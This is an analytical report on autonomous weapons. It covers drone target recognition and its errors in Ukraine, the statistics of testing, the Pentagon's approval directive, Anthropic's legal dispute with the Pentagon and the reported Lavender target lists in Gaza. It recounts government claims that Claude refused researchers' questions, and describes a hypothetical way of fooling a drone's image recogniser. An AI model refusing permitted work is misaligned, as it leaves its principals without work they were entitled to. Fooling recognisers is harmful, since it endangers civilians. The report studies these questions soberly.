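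Bondar thinks Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres, and a petrol-powered version flies more than 100. Its onboard computer looks for vehicles, infrastructure and signs of human activity. Ukrainian technicians found mobile-network modems in V2Us from June and July 2025 but no means of communication in those from October and November, so nobody could have redirected the later drones after launch.

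According to Bondar, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She regards this as a choice the drones made as a group. But V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator may have redirected these seven. Bondar does not give a death toll.

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software was supposed to pick the exact target there, most likely propane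 tanks.

The drone was a Molniya without the usual target lock. As evidence, Meduza reports that the drones of this type that Ukraine recovered had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the roughly six that attacked that day was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the investigators could read its stored pictures of the terrain and the code that listed what to attack.

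The list of targets in the code is the best evidence that the drone could choose its target, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The missing antenna rules out a pilot, but the drone could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. The computer could have been used only for navigation, since a drone can find its way by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model of computer from their photographs, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

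Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April report had mentioned "resulting civilian casualties" from the V2U, though casualties can mean injured people.

The drone in Zaporizhzhia clearly failed, but apparently while steering around a building rather than identifying a target. The software may not have selected a target before the crash. A successful strike could also have killed people, since the plan was to blow up a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing these drones against petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Most of the responsibility for the three deaths therefore lies with whoever chose the petrol station.

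### How an image recogniser finds a target, and how it fails

The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a common program for finding objects in pictures. To train such a program, developers collect thousands of images and have people draw boxes around the objects and label them, for example as "lorry" or "person". The program produces its own boxes and labels, and the training procedure slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers to bring them closer to the human ones. The program learns to recognise a lorry from patterns in the images, without a rule written by a person, and nobody can fully predict what it will do with an unfamiliar image.

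In flight, the program draws boxes around possible objects in each camera frame and gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. The weapon's software discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.6, and can then steer towards the object in the highest-scoring box left. The score reflects how well the image fits patterns from training. Boxes that score 0.9 are not reliably correct nine times in ten, especially when the scene is unlike the training images.

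Suppose the developers trained a drone to find army lorries using pictures taken in summer. Snow on a lorry's roof, fog, or a camouflage net that hides its outline would lower the score the drone gives it. A wreck may also score low if the blast changed its shape, or high if it burned without losing its shape, in which case the drone would be wasted on it. These errors need not kill a bystander. A high score for the wrong object, such as a farmer's lorry of the same make as the army's, is more dangerous. Raising the score required for an attack would not protect the farmer, because his lorry looks like the target, and would mainly make the drone miss more camouflaged army lorries.

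Developers can miss these problems in testing. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain that developers usually split one collection of images at random, train the program on one part and test it on the other. If all the images come from the same summer, the program can do well on the test and still fail in January. Accuracy also declines over a long war as the battlefield changes, for instance when an army adopts new uniforms. Colijn and Podar base these claims on how the technology works and offer no measurements from combat.

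Better training images should help. The Virginia company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian combat drone footage, shot in varied weather and terrain, to its library, according to InternetUA. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone, by contrast, was trained in virtual reality, according to Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed. A simulation can include any number of propane tanks, but only in surroundings its makers thought of. Nobody has shown that this limitation contributed to the crash.

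Kallenborn contrasts these drones with loitering munitions that home in on radars. A child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but an image recogniser might mistake the child for a soldier. Even excellent images cannot settle some questions, such as whether a farmer sold his lorry to the army last week.

### What the error rates measure

The most widely quoted figures from Ukraine come from CSIS, which found, according to The Decoder, that small drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent of the time with automatic guidance at the end of the flight. These are informed estimates, not results from a controlled test, because CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who had products to sell.

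The hit rates for these attacks count how often a drone reached a target that a person had marked, so they do not show how often a drone attacks the wrong thing. The other 20 to 30 per cent presumably includes drones that crashed, drones that the enemy shot down and perhaps some that hit a bystander's car. For a drone that chooses its own targets, a commander would need to know how often it attacks something it has misidentified. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published such a figure.

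CSIS gives a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for one Ukrainian system, Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones by their sound. But Zvook only sends warnings to a command system, where people can check them. We can infer little from this figure about the error rate of cameras that guide a warhead.

Even a low error rate adds up over many encounters, as it did for the Patriots. Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a thousand, and a drone searching along a road sees 500 such vehicles before it finds a military one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

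1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about two flights in five. If the drone saw only ten civilian vehicles, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

### How many people could small drones kill by mistake?

A single-use drone can make only one wrong attack, and its warhead is small. The V2U's warhead weighs at most 3 kilograms, while a 155 mm artillery shell weighs more than 40. One such drone is far less dangerous than the hypothetical drone that carries six missiles and could move on to the next airport. To kill hundreds of people by mistake, an army would have to launch many drones that all failed because of the same flaw, which is called a common-mode failure.

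Russia and Ukraine already use enough drones for one flaw to kill many people if the drones chose their own targets. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, and Russia launched 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, or about 73 a day. If the Molniya-2s had all chosen their own targets, one flaw could have sent a whole day's launches against civilians. At three deaths per drone, as in Zaporizhzhia, about 220 people would have died, far more than at Lohatla or Kunduz. This is close to a worst case, because many of the drones would hit an empty building or nothing at all. It is also hypothetical, since the standard Molniya attacks only what an operator has marked.

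These drones have no radio, so the crews who launch them cannot see what they hit. If the drones shared a flaw, crews might keep launching them all day before learning of the mistake from a reconnaissance aircraft or a news report. Bondar thinks V2Us recognise their companions by markings on the wings and fly in formations of six or seven, although she cannot confirm this. If she is right, one drone's error could also draw in the whole group, even if the others would not have made the same mistake alone.

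On the other hand, few of the drones in this war choose their own targets. The Ukrainian military bought its first 10,000 drones with artificial intelligence in 2024, only about 0.5 per cent of that year's production, and these did not carry out the whole process from finding a target to striking it. Scharre's argument about accidents therefore applies to these weapons only as a fleet, and only once an army uses thousands that select targets. Cheap computers make that fairly easy. (A commander who deliberately sent thousands of them to kill civilians would be a separate danger, since the drones would be working as intended.)

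Kramer reports that some experts argue, on safety grounds, that armies should eventually have to put artificial intelligence in their weapons, because a drone with a camera can make a decision before it strikes, while a shell falls on whoever is there. This is a good argument if the drone replaces a shell that an army would have fired at the same place anyway. It is weaker if the drone goes where nobody would have fired a shell, such as a road full of civilian traffic far behind the front.

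### What secrecy could hide

There appears to be no public record of a target-choosing drone causing mass casualties through a malfunction, and these accounts from Libya and Ukraine include no case of one attacking its own side. The closest they come to an autonomous drone harming people through an error are the Zaporizhzhia crash and, less certainly, the V2U attack of May 2025. Neither clearly involved target-recognition software misidentifying an object.

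This is weak evidence that the drones are safe. Kokhanovskyy's test stayed out of the news for two years, although he considered it a success, and an army has more reason to hide a failure. An explosion may destroy the computer that could show what went wrong, and a drone without a link to its operator sends back no recording. Soldiers who survive a strike cannot tell whether the drone had a pilot. They would naturally assume that it did, because drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties.

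Governments also choose what to publish. Ukraine has good reason to publicize Russian drones that kill civilians and little reason to describe its own mistakes. Outsiders learned about the Zaporizhzhia software only because the Russians had left it unencrypted.

The lack of any report is stronger evidence against a large disaster in a city than against small errors at the front. If dozens of drones had attacked a city by mistake, residents would have filmed it, though they might have taken it for a deliberate raid. An error that killed four soldiers in a trench could be kept completely secret.

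Even complete records might not be enough, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many such flights there have been. Suppose there had been 1,000, all without a wrong attack. If the true rate of wrong attacks were 3 in 1,000 and errors were independent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,000 flights, so the record could rule out only rates higher than 3 in 1,000.

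## The Pentagon's approval rule for autonomous weapons

Combat records may take a long time to show whether an autonomous weapon is safe, since even a thousand flights without an error rule out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000. The Pentagon relies instead on testing and approval before it puts a weapon into service. Its main rule, Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for the US military and bans neither kind. It requires all of them to pass realistic tests, and many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

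In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by early December it did not appear to have published a new version. By then the Pentagon was also in court with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Reducing failures to an acceptable level

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it and later analysed the current version, issued in January 2023, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists quoted the original's aim, which was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The current version has the same aim, which covers both how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing and how much harm it does before someone stops it.

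The directive defines "failure" even more broadly than malfunction, by including human error. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It doesn't mean making failures as rare as possible, since that would require a weapon that never fires. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get new instructions from an operator. A Harpy that dived into the sea after twenty minutes would fit this rule well. The rule would not protect an airport inside the permitted area, though, because a drone that mistook the airport's radar for a military one would still be attacking within the commander's limits.

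### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive is best known for requiring that a weapon be designed to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who studies a stretch of empty sea and sends a weapon to search it for warships may have exercised enough judgment without seeing any of the ships it attacks. In a city, the same requirement might mean that a person has to look at every target.

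This flexibility is useful because a single rule for ship guns and hunting drones would probably be wrong for one of them. But it also lets the officials who review a weapon decide how much control is enough, and their successors could accept much less without changing the directive.

The directive does not treat a machine's decision to kill as wrong in itself. Weapons that use AI must follow five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of these principles forbids a machine from choosing a person as a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns.

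### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the danger to bystanders and comes with a testing plan. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. This time they review the test results, the training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

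Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review as long as they have no autonomous mode. Of the two hypothetical radar-hunting drones, only the one that attacks on its own would therefore need the review. The one that needs an operator's approval to attack would need it too if its designers programmed it to attack new targets whenever it lost its radio link.

The rule also exempts some autonomous weapons, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming. These exemptions apply only to attacks on objects, so a weapon that selects people as targets always needs the review.

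A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt from the approval rule, even though Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption has a good reason, which is that missiles can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Other parts of the directive address what went wrong in 2003. Displays must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officer whose order released the missile at Nathan White's aircraft needed that information.

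The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. The self-driving boat that capsized its towboat off California would not have needed a review, because it carried no weapons. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

The 2023 revision mostly clarified the procedure. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The department's account, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), describes the core of the directive as unchanged.

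Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are, because they have no example of a weapon that the reviewers rejected or made safer. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through a review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret.

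### How much a clean test record proves

Every weapon under the directive, even an exempt one, must go through "rigorous" tests in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The directive does not set a number of trials, but simple statistics show how many would be needed to support a given claim.

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

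(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call 3/n a 95 per cent upper limit because, if the true error rate were higher, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

So 3,000 clean trials support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The Patriots would have needed an error rate below about 1 in 23 million for a good chance of getting through the invasion of Iraq without hitting a friendly aircraft, and showing that would take nearly 70 million clean trials.

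A single wrong attack raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need some 4,700 trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. In practice engineers would fix the fault, but the earlier trials did not test the new software, which might contain another fault. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. This helps them correct mistakes and respond to new enemy tactics, but every update makes the old test results less relevant. It also requires new tests after changes, using simulation where feasible, but a simulation can leave out the same conditions as the original trials.

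Test results also depend on what counts as a trial. The searching drone in the earlier example passed 500 civilian vehicles on each flight and wrongly accepted one in a thousand as a target, so about two flights in five included a false match. If each vehicle counts as a trial, 3,000 clean trials take only six flights. A manufacturer could then truthfully advertise an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for a drone that would often attack civilians.

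### Conditions the tests leave out

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. Tests rarely satisfy either assumption completely. Suppose testers fly 100 trials a day for 30 days at one desert range. If the errors depend on the weather or the angle of the sun, trials on the same day tend to succeed or fail together. The testers then have something closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper limit is about one bad day in ten.

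Testing can easily miss rare conditions. In the earlier example of 1,000 weapons with a shared software flaw, the conditions that triggered the flaw arose on one day in a thousand. Testers working for 100 days would have a 90 per cent chance of never encountering them, however many trials they ran each day. If the flaw appeared only in conditions that never occur at the test range, such as snow, even a million trials there would not reveal it.

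Testers can reduce this problem by deliberately looking for failures, for example by testing at dawn, in smoke, with damaged sensors, and among civilian lorries of the same make as the army's. This finds more flaws than repeating an easy trial, but the error rate in these tests is not a direct estimate of the error rate in war, because the testers chose difficult cases without knowing how often each will occur.

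An enemy makes any such rate unreliable. Suppose a certain arrangement of metal sheets makes a bus look like a missile launcher to a drone's software. The arrangement might never occur by accident, so the drone would pass every test. An enemy who discovered it could put the sheets on every bus in a town. The directive requires tests against "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers can try only the tricks they know or think of, and the enemy can study the weapon for as long as it is in service.

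An enemy might want an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, warned that enemies could provoke friendly fire or civilian deaths so that allied countries would restrict American bases. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger. Testers would miss it if they assumed that an enemy would only try to save his own tanks.

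Testing also achieves little if nobody acts on the results, as the Army's handling of the Patriot's known classification errors showed. More recently, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions.

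The survey covered surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage, so it does not show that anyone broke the directive. But an error rate measured in one place is a poor guide to how a weapon will perform once the army moves to another, and without monitoring nobody would know when the weapon needed new tests.

### The American case for permitting these weapons

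The American government's first argument for permitting autonomous weapons is that existing law makes a separate ban unnecessary. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, so, on this view, using one that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal. The directive also requires lawyers to review each weapon before the military acquires it, and the people who use it must follow the law and their rules of engagement.

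The argument is sound, but it does not show that a particular weapon can comply. A lawyer who wants to know how often a drone mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry has to rely on the testers, and the same 3/n limit applies to their answer. She may also have little time. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

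Repeated reviews may waste time, and delay can get people killed when enemy drones are attacking a base. But a second team may notice what the first one missed. If every service relies on one review, a mistake in it affects all of them. The memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged.

The United States also argues that people remain responsible. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care, and the department's principles make its personnel responsible for how they use AI. The Kunduz investigation offers some support, since the military identified 16 people whose conduct might justify discipline, but in that case people had looked at the hospital and chosen to fire. With an autonomous weapon, an officer might launch an approved drone into an area she has checked carefully, and it might attack a school bus because of a flaw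 that no test revealed. The directive would help investigators find out who approved the drone, but they might conclude that everyone had acted reasonably.

American officials have also argued that greater precision can spare civilians. The estimates from Ukraine support part of this, because automatic guidance made drones several times more likely to hit their marked target, and a drone that misses may hit a house. But a person had chosen those targets, and better aim does not help if the choice is wrong. The gunship at Kunduz hit the building its crew was aiming at, so more accurate guns would not have saved anyone inside.

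To show that autonomous weapons spare civilians, the Pentagon would need to compare the number of mistaken attacks by these weapons and by soldiers on similar missions. It would also have to count the missions it flew only because drones were available. No such comparison appears to be public.

### The rewrite that Trump ordered

Trump gave the order in NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on artificial intelligence that he signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force, though the department may have changed how it applies the text.

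The department could also have waived the senior review. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may do so at the request of one of the officials who would normally conduct it. The separate testing requirement still applies. The clause does not require the department to announce a waiver, and the department does not discuss ordinary reviews either, so the public might never hear of one.

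The White House presents the memorandum as compatible with safety. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. Whether the Pentagon meets these aims depends on the new text. Gallego objected that a rushed revision could weaken the safeguards. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, thought the update might radically change the American approach. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

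The Pentagon is in a hurry to buy these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the officials setting up the command said in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers.

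Combat would provide realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts, both of which test ranges lack. But the military can count destroyed tanks much more easily than mistaken attacks, especially if a drone sends back no video. A contest judged mainly on destroyed targets would favour drones that attack readily, including any that attack too readily.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

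On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under the law on sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

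On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did require one. The majority also disagreed with the California court about why the Pentagon had acted, concluding that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's public statements.

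The Pentagon said it was worried that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, as evidence, the government said Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

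Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation upheld in Washington remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

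Both sides could describe their concern as reliability, but the Pentagon feared a model that refuses a lawful order, while someone worried about malfunctions fears one that attacks the wrong people. A more obedient model would reduce the Pentagon's risk but could still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon could reasonably consider Anthropic a risk, so it did not have to decide whether Claude was accurate enough to select targets.

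Anthropic's demand that its models be kept out of fully autonomous weapons could rest on a belief that they make too many mistakes, a belief that no machine should decide to kill, or both. Its willingness to sell to the military shows only that it did not object to all military work. The limit on surveillance suggests that accuracy was not its only concern in the negotiations, because mass surveillance threatens people's privacy even when it works perfectly. But Anthropic could have objected to surveillance on principle and to autonomous weapons only because they are unreliable.

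Some of Anthropic's supporters made an explicitly moral argument. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Catholic theologians told the appeals court the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. Anthropic may not share their reasoning. Its response to a weapon that had proved reliable in testing would be a clearer sign of its own reasons. If Anthropic objected only to unreliability, it should be willing to relax the limit once a weapon using Claude had passed 30,000 varied and difficult trials without a wrong attack, at least for conditions like those in the trials.

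## Reported machine-made target lists in Gaza

The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review because a person chooses or approves every target, but this is a safeguard only if that person checks each one. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, reported that Israeli officers had approved the killing of people in Gaza after spending about 20 seconds reviewing each name supplied by a computer program called Lavender. The Israeli military denies that it used the program in this way.

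Lavender only processes data, so it is not an autonomous weapon. People ordered the strikes, chose the bombs and flew the aircraft. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction. But the case raises the question of whether human approval changes anything when the approver barely checks each target.

### What the officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They served in the war that began after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to establish each man's rank, address and whereabouts. After the attack, the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, and officers could not research tens of thousands of names by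 hand.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it scored other people by how closely they resembled those members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that such a program could use, including changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

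In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the training data combined a few confirmed militants with a large unlabelled population. A program trained this way has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

The army set a threshold score, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

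About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then expected them to treat the list almost as an order. For junior targets, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, because the military wings have no women. B. could tell this from a voice in about 20 seconds, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

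Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night, and usually with unguided bombs if the target was junior. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. For some senior commanders it allowed more than 100. B. recalled that the limit for junior targets fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again.

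The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the army approving the list only about two weeks into the war.

### The military's denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their own description of Lavender in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) call Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence, and say that nobody may identify a target from it alone. According to the IDF, an analyst has to identify the target and an intelligence officer has to approve the identification. An operational commander then assesses the civilian harm expected from each strike and decides whether to carry it out.

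The least convincing part of the IDF's response to the Guardian is its denial that it used artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The Jerusalem Post reported that three people familiar with Lavender had told The Washington Post that the system scored people on how likely they were to be members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He may have been describing a program other than Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions, but the military evidently had the kind of software it later denied using.

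It is harder to establish how carefully officers checked the names. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be partly true if strict rules were ignored during a few frantic weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

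The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, added testimony from 24 unnamed military insiders. The military answered that nobody could verify their identities and that only people select and approve strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. UA.News' *NAZA premieres in Venice with Israeli military testimony* reports that one participant said Lavender had flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes. That number need not contradict the figure of 37,000 people, since one person can use several phones.

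Yuval Abraham, who directed the film with Rachel Szor, says several sources support each of its main claims. But he had also reported on Lavender earlier, and the film builds on articles published between 2023 and 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. The film is therefore not independent confirmation of that reporting, and neither is Woodcock and Rehak's legal analysis, which relies largely on the same journalism.

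The case against the military is credible, but nobody has proved it with records. There also appears to be no public count of how many marked people the air force killed. The calculations and moral arguments below assume that the officers' account is broadly right.

### Ten per cent of 37,000

If the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list, the number of people wrongly marked was

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

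This is the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed, and it does not include anyone near a target when the bomb fell. The rate is the share of marked people who did not belong on the list. An error rate of 10 per cent across all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents would have meant 230,000 errors.

If the sample contained 300 people, the usual 95 per cent margin would put the error rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The definition of a correct answer matters more than this sampling uncertainty. The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government. If they counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they would have recorded a civilian as a correct identification.

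The sample is also weak evidence about people added after the army lowered the threshold. Sylvia (2025) warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with a good system. If a lower threshold added 10,000 names and 30 per cent of them were wrong, there would be another 3,000 errors that a sample taken before the change would not reveal.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and grief and anger can distort judgment. The IDF said in a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. Lavender may have made fewer errors per name than exhausted analysts would have. But if analysts working by hand had wrongly marked 20 per cent of a list of 50 commanders, they would have endangered ten innocent people and their families.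 Lavender, with half that error rate, endangered 3,700 because its list was much longer.

Better identification would also have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 houses, each containing one marked man and five civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 10 per cent of the marked men are civilians marked by mistake, 5,100 civilians die in total. A perfect list would spare those 100 men and the 500 people living with them. The other 4,500 civilians would still die, because they live with correctly identified men.

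The army reportedly permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. Multiplying these limits by the number of targets does not give a death toll, because some houses would have been empty except for the target. Rehak mistakenly treats the lower limit as a minimum when he says that the system was configured to cause at least 1,500 civilian deaths per 100 targets.

### Errors accepted in advance

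The army had measured Lavender's error rate before it approved the list, and one officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically", so a wrong name did not show that anything had broken. A wrongly marked man's death was unintended in one sense, since the officers wanted to kill members of Hamas, but it was hardly a malfunction like the one at Lohatla, where nobody on the range expected the gun to fire on its own side.

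Harm from errors that a policy accepts can continue for as long as the policy does, which makes it more persistent than harm from a malfunction. Soldiers who see a gun firing at their own side try to stop it, but officers who expect one name in ten to be wrong have no reason to stop when they learn of a mistake within that rate.

Commanders accept some error with every weapon, and the Pentagon's directive allows for it, but an army should not accept an error it could easily have prevented. The laws of war also require soldiers to treat someone as a civilian if they doubt his status. The laws do not set a percentage of doubt at which this rule applies, but an officer has some reason for doubt if he knows that one name in ten is wrong and has not looked at the evidence for the name he is considering.

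### What a 20-second check can change

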